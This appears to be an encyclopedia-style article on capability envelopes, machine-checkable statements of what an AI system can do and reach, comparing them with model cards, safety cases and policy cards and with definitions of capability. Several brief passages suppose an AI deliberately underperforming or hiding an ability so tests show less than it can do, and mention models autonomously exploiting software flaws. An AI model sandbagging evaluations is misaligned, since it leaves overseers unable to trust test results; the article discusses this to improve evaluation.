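# Capability envelopes: machine-checkable statements of what an AI system can do

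## What a capability envelope is

A capability envelope is a statement of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can and cannot do under stated conditions, written so that software can check it against evidence or the running system. A company might consult one before it gives an AI agent (a system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) access to its code. An auditor might compare one with test results or activity logs. No standard defines the term, which can describe what a model is able to do when it tries or what its tools and permissions let it affect.

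### Ability and access

In work on the security of AI agents, a capability envelope covers an agent's tools and permissions. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, says it consists of the model's identity, tool definitions and permission scopes. Zhou excludes conversation history and user instructions because they change with every interaction, whereas a change to the envelope should require fresh authorisation. In one of Zhou's attack scenarios, an agent with credentials for generating code and running unit tests gains a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its old credentials stay valid under existing security frameworks. Zhou's remedy is a certificate that stops working when the tool list changes. A practitioner's blog post, *Capability Envelopes*, uses the term in the same way. In the post, the envelope determines which tools an agent sees, which arguments each tool accepts,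 and which actions run automatically, need review or are refused. The post distinguishes this boundary from the model's skill, calling it "narrower than the model's reasoning ability".

Evaluators try to measure a model's skill. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a capability claim as a claim about the tasks a system completes when testers have set it up to show its "strongest credible performance". *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) likewise separates average performance from what an agent can accomplish at best, with enough resources to get around incidental failures such as being blocked by a CAPTCHA.

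"Capability" can refer to a system's skill or to its access, and a single document can use the word in both senses. In the governance framework of *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), an agent's capabilities include choosing the best tool for a subtask, which is a skill, and processing payments within authorised limits, which depends at least as much on whether someone has connected a payment service. Two narrower terms separate these senses. An ability claim is about how well a model performs a class of tasks when it tries, given stated tools, prompts and resources. An access claim is about which tools, data and actions a system can reach, whatever its skill.

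What a system can bring about depends on both. A brilliant programmer without the password changes nothing in a company's code, and a clumsy one with the password may wreck it. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, gives the point a mathematical form. Let $D$ be the set of all decision rules that a system's information, tools and permissions would support, and let $c(d)$ be the cost of carrying out rule $d$. With a budget $s$ of computing, time or money, the system can realise only

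$$F_s = \{d \in D : c(d) \le s\}.$$

Liu's "finite envelope" is this smaller set together with random mixtures of its rules. More reasoning can enlarge $F_s$, but never beyond $D$, while a new tool or data source can enlarge $D$.

Liu illustrates the gap with a toy task. Two switches are each on or off at random, and the system must report whether they differ. If it sees only the first switch, it is right half the time however long it thinks. A successor that sees both could in principle be right every time. But Liu stipulates that, at the same budget, the successor can only apply the reversed rule, so it is always wrong despite having more access. The example is contrived, but in real upgrades too, a longer tool list is weak evidence of performance, and a good test score is weak evidence of what the system could do with another tool.

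### Models, systems and tests

People usually attribute abilities to a model, but claims about access only make sense for a system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions often leave the boundary between the two unclear. They propose a practical division for present-day neural networks. A model is the trained parameters and their architecture. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from and delivers outputs to an environment, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. On this division, the system has the capacity to act, so "this model can repair software" is shorthand for a claim about some system that contains the model.

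Much of the rest of that system is the scaffold, the software that gives a model prompts, memory, tools and repeated attempts. OpenAI calls it the harness, and notes that a model may finish a long task with a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it with a simpler one. An evaluation is a particular test or measurement, and a capability evaluation measures performance on chosen tasks. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. Government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union treat elicitation as part of the measurement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that without effective elicitation, testers risk badly misjudging what a model can do, since a prompt that suits a model poorly reveals little about how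 it would respond to a good one.

OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI systems attacked a simulated computer network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the highest budget tried. OpenAI advises reporting such a score as performance under that harness and budget, not as the most the system can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is a claim about one test configuration. An ability claim in an envelope therefore has to include its operating conditions, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and kind of user under which it is supposed to hold.

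### Ancestors in aviation and driving

The word "envelope" comes from aviation. A flight envelope specifies, at a minimum, the combinations of altitude and Mach number (airspeed relative to the speed of sound) at which an aircraft type must work properly. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) describe a notional machine-learning component that handles part of the takeoff in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. The component's operating region runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff, so either the component is unfit for them or someone has left out a requirement. There is also too little takeoff data from below sea level to train on, so the learned model inside the component gets a smaller region that starts at 0 feet. Explicit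 limits make both problems easier to spot than a phrase like "suitable for takeoff" would.

Aviation also has a rough counterpart to the split between ability and access. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) distinguishes the flight envelope, the most an aircraft's design allows, from the operating envelope, the practical limits within which an airline normally flies it. The parallel is imperfect because an airline's limits sit inside the manufacturer's, whereas a company can give an AI agent permission to do things it does badly.

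The closer precedent is the operational design domain, a concept used for self-driving cars. The engineering body SAE defines it as the operating conditions for which engineers have specifically designed a driving automation system, including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, shows how to express such a domain in a form that a program could evaluate. For example, a car may be allowed to operate only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. Each condition is written as an attribute, a relation and a value: road type = motorway, pedestrian present = false, speed < 60 km/h. Each is either true or false at any given time and place. Even in this simple example, the translation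 changes the speed limit slightly, because a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h meets the original condition but not the formal one.

Road vehicles now have standards for defining these domains. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets requirements for the categories and format of a domain definition. OpenODD 1.0.0, from the car industry standards association ASAM (2025), is a data model for writing domains in spreadsheets or in YAML, a plain-text format of labels and values. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) uses YAML to define the domain of a parking assistant, which may operate when its supported conditions hold and its unsupported conditions do not. The supported conditions are a curved parking space more than 12 metres long. The unsupported conditions require both a bad surface (a puddle or snow) and a bad location (on the shoulder, or partly in the vehicle's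 own lane), so snow alone would not rule out operation.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the idea to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argued that general-purpose models have no defined operational envelope, and that without one, the number of possible applications makes their risks intractable to evaluate. The proposal is sound but incomplete, because a capability envelope must also cover what a system can do outside its intended use. Flight envelopes and operational design domains describe where a machine works properly and leave open what it might do elsewhere. A car designed for motorways, for example, can still drive into a field. People who ask whether an AI system can help to build a weapon or break into a network want to know what it can do beyond that boundary, and saying that it wasn't designed for such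 tasks doesn't answer them.

### Readable, checkable, verified

A statement in a file may not be testable, and one that passes a test may still be false. Three grades distinguish these cases, and a single line about network access can illustrate all three.

- Machine-readable means in a fixed format that software can parse. Example: a file contains the line "network: none".
- Machine-checkable means that a program can decide whether given evidence satisfies the claim. Example: a program searches a log of the agent's connections and reports a failure if it finds one.
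- Verified means that somebody has run the check on evidence they have good reason to trust, and the claim passed. Example: an auditor runs that program on a complete log which the agent had no means of altering, and finds no connection.

*AgentBound* (2025) describes a file of the first kind, a manifest for programs that offer tools to AI agents. A manifest lists the tools and permissions a system declares. This one takes its permissions from a predefined vocabulary, such as reading environment variables or executing operating-system commands. At runtime, an enforcement engine requires the agent to refine these general entries into specific permissions. To help human reviewers, the manifest also includes a short English description of the program's purpose, which software can parse but, unlike the permissions, can't enforce.

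The parking assistant shows the step from the first grade to the second. A logic solver cannot work on YAML directly, so Rafie and colleagues wrote a compiler that translates the domain and a description of the current situation into formulas. In their example, the space is 13 metres long and curved, but the car is on the shoulder and the surface is snow-covered. The solver finds that the situation contradicts the domain, so the assistant must not operate. The tool cannot reach the third grade because the solver takes the reported situation as given. If a sensor had mistaken the snow for dry asphalt, the solver would have reasoned correctly and still let the car park. ASAM's concept paper for its own standard accordingly lists "machine readable" and "measurable and verifiable" as separate requirements.

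Claims about ability can be made checkable in the same way. "Good at Python" is vague in any file format. *TessIndex* (2026), a proposed identity system for AI agents and tools, accepts a capability only if it comes with a defined interface, constraints and representative subtasks. Each entry also names a predicate, a true-or-false test that runs in a protected area of a processor, so the claim can be checked. How much a pass shows about an agent's ability still depends on how well the test represents the tasks the agent will meet.

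### An invented example

Suppose a software company uses a coding agent. The agent, the company and the envelope are all invented. The agent may read one repository (the stored code of a project) and write to one branch, a separate line of changes that takes effect only when a person merges it. It may also run tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps programs away from the rest of the machine. It has no network connection. Its envelope contains three claims:

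1. The agent fixes at least a stated share of a defined class of software issues.
2. It succeeds at a named dangerous task, turning a published software flaw into a working attack, in at most a stated share of attempts.
3. It can reach only the listed resources: the repository, the branch and the sandbox.

The first is a lower-bound claim about ability, and each genuine fix on a fair sample of issues supports it. The second is an upper-bound claim about ability. Failed attempts support it only to the extent that the testers drew out the agent's best performance, and an agent that deliberately held back would produce the same record as one that lacked the skill. The third is a claim about access, and the evidence for it is mostly in the software that grants or refuses each request, regardless of how capable the agent is.

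The first two claims also depend on the third. If an administrator gives the agent a web browser, the third claim becomes false, and the test results no longer support the first two, because the testers measured an agent without a browser. The third claim covers only what the agent reaches directly. Once a person merges the branch, the agent's code may run on machines with a network connection.

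## How it differs from model cards, risk assessments and safety cases

Capability envelopes are closely related to model cards, system cards, risk assessments, safety cases and policy cards. The sentence "the agent can find flaws in web software" could appear in any of these documents, but it would serve a different purpose in each.

| Document | Main claim | Usual author | What would show it false | Can software test it? |
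|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | What a model is for, how its developers built it and how it scored | The model's developer | A wrong fact or score; leaving a topic out is not an error | Rarely, since most of it is prose |
| System card | How a product performed in named tests, and which safeguards surround it | The company releasing the product | A rerun under the same conditions with a clearly different result | Single scores, given the test and its settings |
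| Risk assessment | How likely and how severe harm is | Developer, customer or outside assessor | Far more or less harm than forecast, over a long enough period | Only the arithmetic |
| Safety case | The system is safe enough for a given use | Developer or operator | Serious harm in that use; a false premise only removes support | Some premises, but not whether they suffice |
| Policy card | What an agent must and must not do | The organisation deploying the agent | Nothing, because an agent that breaks a rule does not make it false | The format, and logged actions against the rules |
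| Capability envelope | What a system can and cannot do under stated conditions | Developer or operator | Evidence that fails the test attached to a claim | Yes, but a pass is only as good as the evidence |

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a structured document that accompanies a trained model, with sections such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) traces the format to a 2019 proposal by Mitchell and colleagues at Google. Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share models, helped make the format popular by adopting it.

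In a model card, the example sentence might appear under intended use, without a success rate or any mention of the tools the model needs. The developer might also leave it out. A model card doesn't have to be complete, so a reader can't conclude that the model lacks an ability because the card doesn't list it.

A system card covers a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk arises in the whole system, not just in the model. It lists cards from OpenAI and Anthropic for their leading models, 22 from Meta for systems such as Facebook's feeds, and Microsoft's "Transparency Notes", which serve much the same purpose. These documents share no standard structure.

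The best system cards already contain much of what an envelope would need. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI judges that its model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. In one test, the model attacked a widely used browser. It had web access, the browser's source code, debugging tools and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of a task). After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that turned out to lack some of the production protections, and after 12 more hours it had one on the official release. This result describes an ability and the conditions under which the model showed it, but doesn't include a success rate.

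The same card shows why the conditions matter. Without public internet access, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware in tests by the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most challenges of medium or greater difficulty remain unsolved. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's staff saw the model defeat a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. These results may be compatible, since the testers used different set-ups and may have meant different things by "hardened". But a program that searched the card for "hardened" would find one report of success and one of failure.

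The card's evidence for the example sentence is also uneven. In ExploitGym, one of its larger tests, 502 of the 869 challenges involve programs written in C or C++, 186 involve the Linux kernel and 181 involve V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI retired CVE-Bench, a test on known flaws in web applications, because its models scored too close to the maximum for the test to be informative. The card therefore offers strong evidence about flaws in a browser and much less about flaws in the code behind an online shop. "Web software" could mean either, so an envelope would have to specify which, as in this invented entry: "finds a confirmed flaw in at least 60% of a named set of web applications, given the source code, four hours and no internet access".

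### Risk assessments

An assessor would start from that entry and ask who will have the agent, how many of them will use it to attack someone, what will stop some of those attackers and how much damage the others will do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, so the agent's ability is only one input to the assessment.

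A simple model makes the gap visible. Suppose that $n$ attempted attacks a year get past the safeguards, that each succeeds with probability $p$, and that a successful attack costs $h$ on average. The expected yearly damage is

$$R = n \times p \times h.$$

An envelope can supply $p$, at least for attackers who work under its operating conditions. If $p = 0.1$ and $h$ = \$1 million, an assessor who expects 20 attempts a year estimates the risk at \$2 million a year, and one who expects 2,000 estimates it at \$200 million. Their estimates differ a hundredfold even though they agree on every line of the envelope. Agreeing on $n$ as well might not settle how much risk the agent adds, because some of those attackers would have succeeded without it. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a limit that accounts for this: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount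 of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

They also judge that abilities are easier to evaluate than risks, and that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They advise companies to use limits on risk to help decide which abilities call for extra safeguards, and then to rely mainly on tests of ability. An envelope would fit the second step.

A risk assessment also depends on who writes it. Sherman and Eisenberg (2024), in *AI Risk Profiles*, propose a standard risk disclosure with nine categories of risk. They work at Credo AI, an AI governance company, and wrote sample profiles of five products from public information, without the vendors' help. They concede that choosing which harmful scenarios to include leaves "significant latitude for subjectivity". An outsider can include facts that embarrass the developer, but can't draw on tests that only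 the developer has seen. A tick in the profiles' mitigation column means that the developer has done something about a risk, compared with a model trained only for performance, not that the remaining risk is low.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case often takes the form of a diagram that links a main claim to the arguments and evidence beneath it.

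In a safety case, "the agent can find flaws in web software" would be a premise. A company might add the premises that the agent can reach only the company's own code and that an engineer reviews each flaw it reports, then conclude that the agent is safe enough for internal use. An envelope could supply the first two premises, but it doesn't contain the third or the conclusion. Other safety cases are based instead on a system's inability to do harm, so they require an upper-bound claim.

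Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety-case framework for attaching evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect the two. A company would make the same mistake if it cited an envelope as evidence that a system is safe without explaining why the envelope supports that conclusion. More broadly, Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for advanced AI rely on tests of the finished system. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. By that standard, an envelope is useful but partial evidence, because it describes the finished system but not the decisions that produced it.

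### Policy cards

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file of rules for a deployed agent. Each rule names the actor, the action, the resource, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation to a person. A company might allow its flaw-finding agent to scan the company's test site, require approval before it scans the live site and deny scans of anyone else's sites.

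These rules don't show whether the agent would find anything. Mavračić's validator is a program that checks the card itself, so a card could pass even if the agent ignored every rule in it. The validator confirms, for instance, that the card doesn't expire before it takes effect and that every rule uses one of the three permitted effects.

Enforcement closes part of this gap. Zhou's proposed certificate, for instance, holds a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the approved tool list, which software checks against the current list before it grants access. Mavračić likewise intends policy cards to feed enforcement software. Once such software blocks a forbidden action, the system can no longer take it, so the rule supports an access claim. Until then, an envelope that copied its limits from a policy card would list only what the company wants the system not to do.

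### How complete the existing documents are

Puhlfürß and colleagues drew 43 ethical requirements from published guidelines and documentation frameworks, such as explaining a model's limitations or its effects on privacy. They looked for these requirements in ten model cards. The five cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 of the requirements between them, and the five from models then trending on Hugging Face covered 11. Developers wrote most about what their models could do and how well they performed. None of the ten cards discussed trade-offs between design goals or how a model explains its output. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the researchers' suspicion that developers may treat model cards as marketing.

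Even when developers include a piece of information, software may not find it because section names vary. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) counted 947 different section names across the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them.

A much larger study looked at what a program can recover. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model, including its datasets, licences and documentation. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, which collects information from a model's page and scores the result out of 100. The average was 54.3 and the maximum 68.7. Coverage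 varied enormously by field:

| Field | Share of files that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name, type and version | 100% |
| Description, including placeholder text | 99.99% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to version-controlled source code | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters (settings of the model or its training) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
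| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Metric | 0% |

The zeros probably reflect the tool more than what developers disclose. Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in over 90% of their 100 cards, so it is hard to believe that nearly 98,000 models had none. Erfan and colleagues also warn that how the tool extracts data may affect which fields appear. The study is therefore weak evidence of what developers disclose, but better evidence of how much reaches a program, which is what matters for an envelope. The two rows on descriptions also show that a field can be present but uninformative, since almost every file had a description and only 211 had any real content.

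Operating conditions are reported even less often. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) grouped about 102,000 published test results on 5,816 models into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. Reports of agent tests never included the evaluation's plan or limits. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average. These omissions matter because reported scores often conflict. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

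### The case against another document

These findings could support improving system cards instead of creating a new kind of file. OpenAI's card already reports abilities, with many of their test conditions, in more detail than an envelope is likely to hold. Reuel and colleagues point out that filling in new forms by hand duplicates work and that evaluators have historically not adopted such forms. Mamirov and colleagues reject a wholly new documentation standard for similar reasons. More forms may also not make the documentation more accurate. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents produced merely to rubber-stamp a decision, and an envelope could become such a document.

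The objection is right that a false score stays false in any format, and it also holds for forms that people must fill in by hand. But an envelope needn't be filled in by hand. Reuel and colleagues convert records from existing evaluation software into a common format, and Mamirov and colleagues propose adding a layer of 20 to 30 essential fields to existing cards. A developer could likewise take an envelope's ability claims from test records and its access claims from the system's configuration, and keep the system card for explanation.

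Software could reject a machine-readable ability claim that came without a computing budget, an omission that human readers easily miss. It could also alert customers to corrections. On September 22, 2026, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because of a misconfigured evaluation. The correction appears in the card's change log, where a customer who had already relied on the old scores would have to look for it. A program that used a machine-readable version of the card could have flagged the change the same day.

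## What it means to say that a system can do something

Before software can check the claim that an agent "can find flaws in web software", someone has to decide what "can" means. One lucky find is enough on a loose reading, while a strict reading might exclude an agent that finds flaws every day but sometimes refuses. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin draw on a century of philosophical work on human abilities. They hold, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

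### From one success to an ability

Harding and Sharadin reach this definition by revising simpler ones. Their example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He could judge one vase correctly by guessing, so he has to succeed over a range of vases. The same goes for models. A program that picked every word at random would have some chance of answering an arithmetic question correctly, but hardly anyone would say it could do arithmetic.

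Failures can mislead too. A model may do badly because its prompt is poor, just as Kevin may do badly because the room is dim. That suggests a less strict definition, under which a model can do something if it does it reliably in at least some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning practitioners work with this definition.

This is too generous, because even regular success can be a coincidence. Kevin may have memorised the labels of these particular vases. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right without adding anything. BERT, an early language model, scored well at judging whether one statement follows from another, largely by using crude rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

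Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across the test questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was aiming at X, then it succeeds at X. They call this aiming "trying", but they don't assume that a model has a will or intentions.

They also propose a behavioural test for it. The output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If a model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and replacing "what is 23 + 34?" with "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. The model told to say 57 fails on the new number. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails on the new wording, even if it happened to say 57 the first time.

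To check whether a model can do something, an evaluator can write many questions, run the model on them under several set-ups, discard the outputs that fail the test for trying, and see whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set-up.

### Whether the test matches the ability

To examine Kevin, a tester has to choose the vases and decide what counts as a correct verdict. Harding and Sharadin call this an operationalisation construct, which is a way of generating queries plus a success condition for each. For addition, the queries could be pairs of numbers and the success condition could be giving the right total. The tester still has to put each query into words to make it an input, and the wording can affect the result.

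A construct has construct validity if it resembles the ability we want to measure. We could use Yuan dynasty vases to test Kevin's eye for Ming forgeries only if the two kinds are similar enough. A construct has ecological validity if it resembles the conditions of real use. A system that will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies should be tested on many of them. A set of practice websites with planted flaws might be a good test for a tutoring tool but a poor one for an agent that will examine a bank's code.

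Validity can fail for a reason that looks trivial. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model whose score on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, fell by almost 47% to 25.14 after further training. The model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, because the further training had left out the signal that teaches a model when to stop. Restoring that signal, with no change to the training data, raised the score to 66.44, higher than before the further training. The score of 25.14 was a badly wrong measure of reasoning, but a fair enough measure of whether the model could deliver an answer in the required form, which might matter to a customer whose software reads those answers.

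### Where the model ends

Like Sun and colleagues, Harding and Sharadin count only the parameters and architecture as the model. The prompt, the method for choosing each next word and even the component that splits text into tokens count as background conditions. They admit this boundary is largely a convention. Their rule of thumb is that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model, and that a sufficiently complex scaffold produces something new.

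For an envelope, recording everything on both sides of the line matters more than where the line falls. Suppose, for example, a perfect content filter blocks every harmful output before the user sees it. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the ability as deployed. An envelope for the filtered product could truthfully include an upper bound that would be false for the same model without the filter.

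### What counts as trying

Discarding the outputs on which a model doesn't try changes the denominator of its success rate. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests to write an attack, refuses 90 and succeeds at nine of the other ten. It succeeds on 9% of requests and 90% of attempts. A customer who wants the work done needs the 9% figure, since a refusal is useless to them. Someone worried about misuse should pay more attention to the 90%, because a different prompt may remove the refusals. But ten attempts are little evidence, and Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing broad conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

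Harding and Sharadin explain safety training in these terms. Training on human feedback makes a model much less likely to attempt hate speech but apparently leaves it able to write it, since clever prompts or a little further training can undo the effect. Perfect safety training would be a problem for the definition. If no prompt could ever get the model to try, "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, although most people would say the model had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest fixing this by requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, and they measure availability by the probability that the model produces text that amounts to that action.

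The behavioural test is cruder than the definition behind it. Only changes that alter the correct answer are informative, since an expert's verdict should stay the same if a tester swaps one forged vase for another. With long outputs, even an irrelevant change can alter the text. For example, a coding agent may respond to a reworded bug report with a different but equally good repair, so the tester has to compare what the repairs do. A model that worked out every sum and then added one to conceal its ability would also pass as an adder that keeps making mistakes. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone may not show whether a model is trying, and that evaluators may have to examine its internal computation.

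### How reliable is reliable?

The definition doesn't set a numerical threshold. Harding and Sharadin say that the threshold depends on the ability, and that for something like hate speech a single success may be cause for concern. Three formal definitions from 2026 are more specific, but they conflict with one another.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who study how to transfer skills between models, use an average. A capability is present if

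$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}[m(q,p)] \ge \tau,$$

where $m(q,p)$ is the model's performance on query $q$ with prompt $p$, and $\tau$ is a baseline. The average must also be significantly above the baseline and survive small changes of wording. Now take a model that succeeds 95% of the time with one prompt and 5% of the time with each of nine others. If all ten prompts are equally likely, its average is 14%. With a baseline of 50%, it lacks the capability on this definition but has it on Harding and Sharadin's, for whom one good prompt is enough. The average suits a company whose customers write their own prompts. It could badly mislead someone trying to rule out misuse, because an attacker can look for the one prompt that works.

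Balasubramanian and colleagues partly allow for this by distinguishing latent capabilities, which prompting or intervention can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. In one experiment, they used a pattern from a larger model to alter a small model's internal activations. The small model's accuracy on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without further training. If the baseline is 15%, whether the small model "had" the capability depends on whether the operating conditions include that intervention.

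Defining capability task by task helps identify the tasks a system never solves, which an average can hide. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of success on each task separately. It classes a task as practically impossible for a model if that probability is below about 0.023, a cut-off derived from zero successes in 128 attempts. A task is reliably solvable if the probability is at least 0.125, or an average of at least one success in eight attempts. Tasks in between are transitional.

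"Reliably" is too strong a word here, because at a probability of 0.125, all eight attempts fail about a third of the time. Whether a task is "practically impossible" also depends on how many attempts someone can make. Wang and colleagues give the example of a task with five independent steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. Its probability of completing the whole task is $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$, well inside the impossible range. Yet someone who could make 1,000 independent attempts, and recognise a success, would have about a 91% chance of getting one. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability for the whole task rises to $0.7^5 \approx 0.168$ and the task becomes "reliably solvable", so the model has a new capability by this definition even though it has learnt no new kind of step.

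Liu's "finite envelope" is the set of decision rules that a system can carry out within a given budget. For finite sets of situations and actions, Liu proves that a new system does at least as well as an old one on every task at the same budget exactly when its finite envelope contains the old system's. When it doesn't, Liu defines the smallest budget at which the new system could again do everything the old one did. The claim that an upgrade can do whatever its predecessor could may therefore be false at one budget and true at a larger one. Nobody can list such a set for a modern language model, so Liu's definition is more useful as a reason to include a budget in such claims than as a way to measure ability.

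### A claim in six parts

These definitions differ because each leaves open something that another fixes. An ability claim that a program can check needs all of the following:

1. a task class, with a rule for drawing tasks from it and a test for success;
2. operating conditions;
3. a resource budget, such as time, money, tokens or attempts;
4. a success threshold;
5. a direction, "at least" or "at most";
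6. a confidence level.

Let $r(T,c,b)$ be a system's success rate on task class $T$ under conditions $c$ with budget $b$, and let $\theta$ be the threshold. A lower-bound claim is

$$r(T,c,b) \ge \theta \quad \text{for the stated } c,$$

and an upper-bound claim is

$$r(T,c,b) \le \theta \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in a stated set } C.$$

Under the conditional analysis, one set-up in which the system succeeds is enough to show that it can do something, but a claim that it can't is true only if the system fails in every set-up the claim covers.

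The invented entry about web applications says that the agent finds a confirmed flaw in at least 60% of them, given the source code and four hours each. With a confidence level added, say 95%, the entry has all six parts. If any part is missing, the claim could be either true or false for the same agent, as these invented figures show.

| Part left out | A reading that makes the claim true | A reading that makes it false |
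|---|---|---|
| Task class | It succeeds on 80% of small blogs | It succeeds on 20% of payment systems |
| Operating conditions | It succeeds on 65% with the source code | It succeeds on 25% without it |
| Resource budget | It succeeds on 65% in four hours | It succeeds on 30% in one hour |
| Success threshold | 65% is at least half | 65% is not at least nine-tenths |
| Direction | 65% is at least 60% | 65% is not at most 60% |
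| Confidence level | 130 successes in 200 tests support the claim at 90% confidence | The same tests don't support it at 95% |

The confidence level is a slightly different case. The agent has a true success rate whether or not anyone states a confidence level, so "the rate is at least 60%" is already true or false. Nobody can observe that rate directly, but a program can check whether the evidence supports the claim once someone specifies how strong the support must be.

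### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026, the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

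ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two set-ups in its account of the model's predecessor. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's scores and total costs varied with the set-up and with how much reasoning the testers asked for:

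| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, because the model finished the games in fewer actions. A budget therefore needs a specified unit. On the standard harness, a $30,000 limit would rule out the three lower settings in the table, while a limit on reasoning effort might rule out the highest.

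Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best, provided that the model is really trying and the conditions don't supply the answer. The adapter seems fair by this test, since it preserves the model's own reasoning and supplies no solutions. On their account, 100% is the better guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, but 70.3% is more useful to someone who has to use the standard harness. An envelope can include both scores as separate claims. An upper bound of 75% would be true for the standard harness but not for any conditions that include the adapter.

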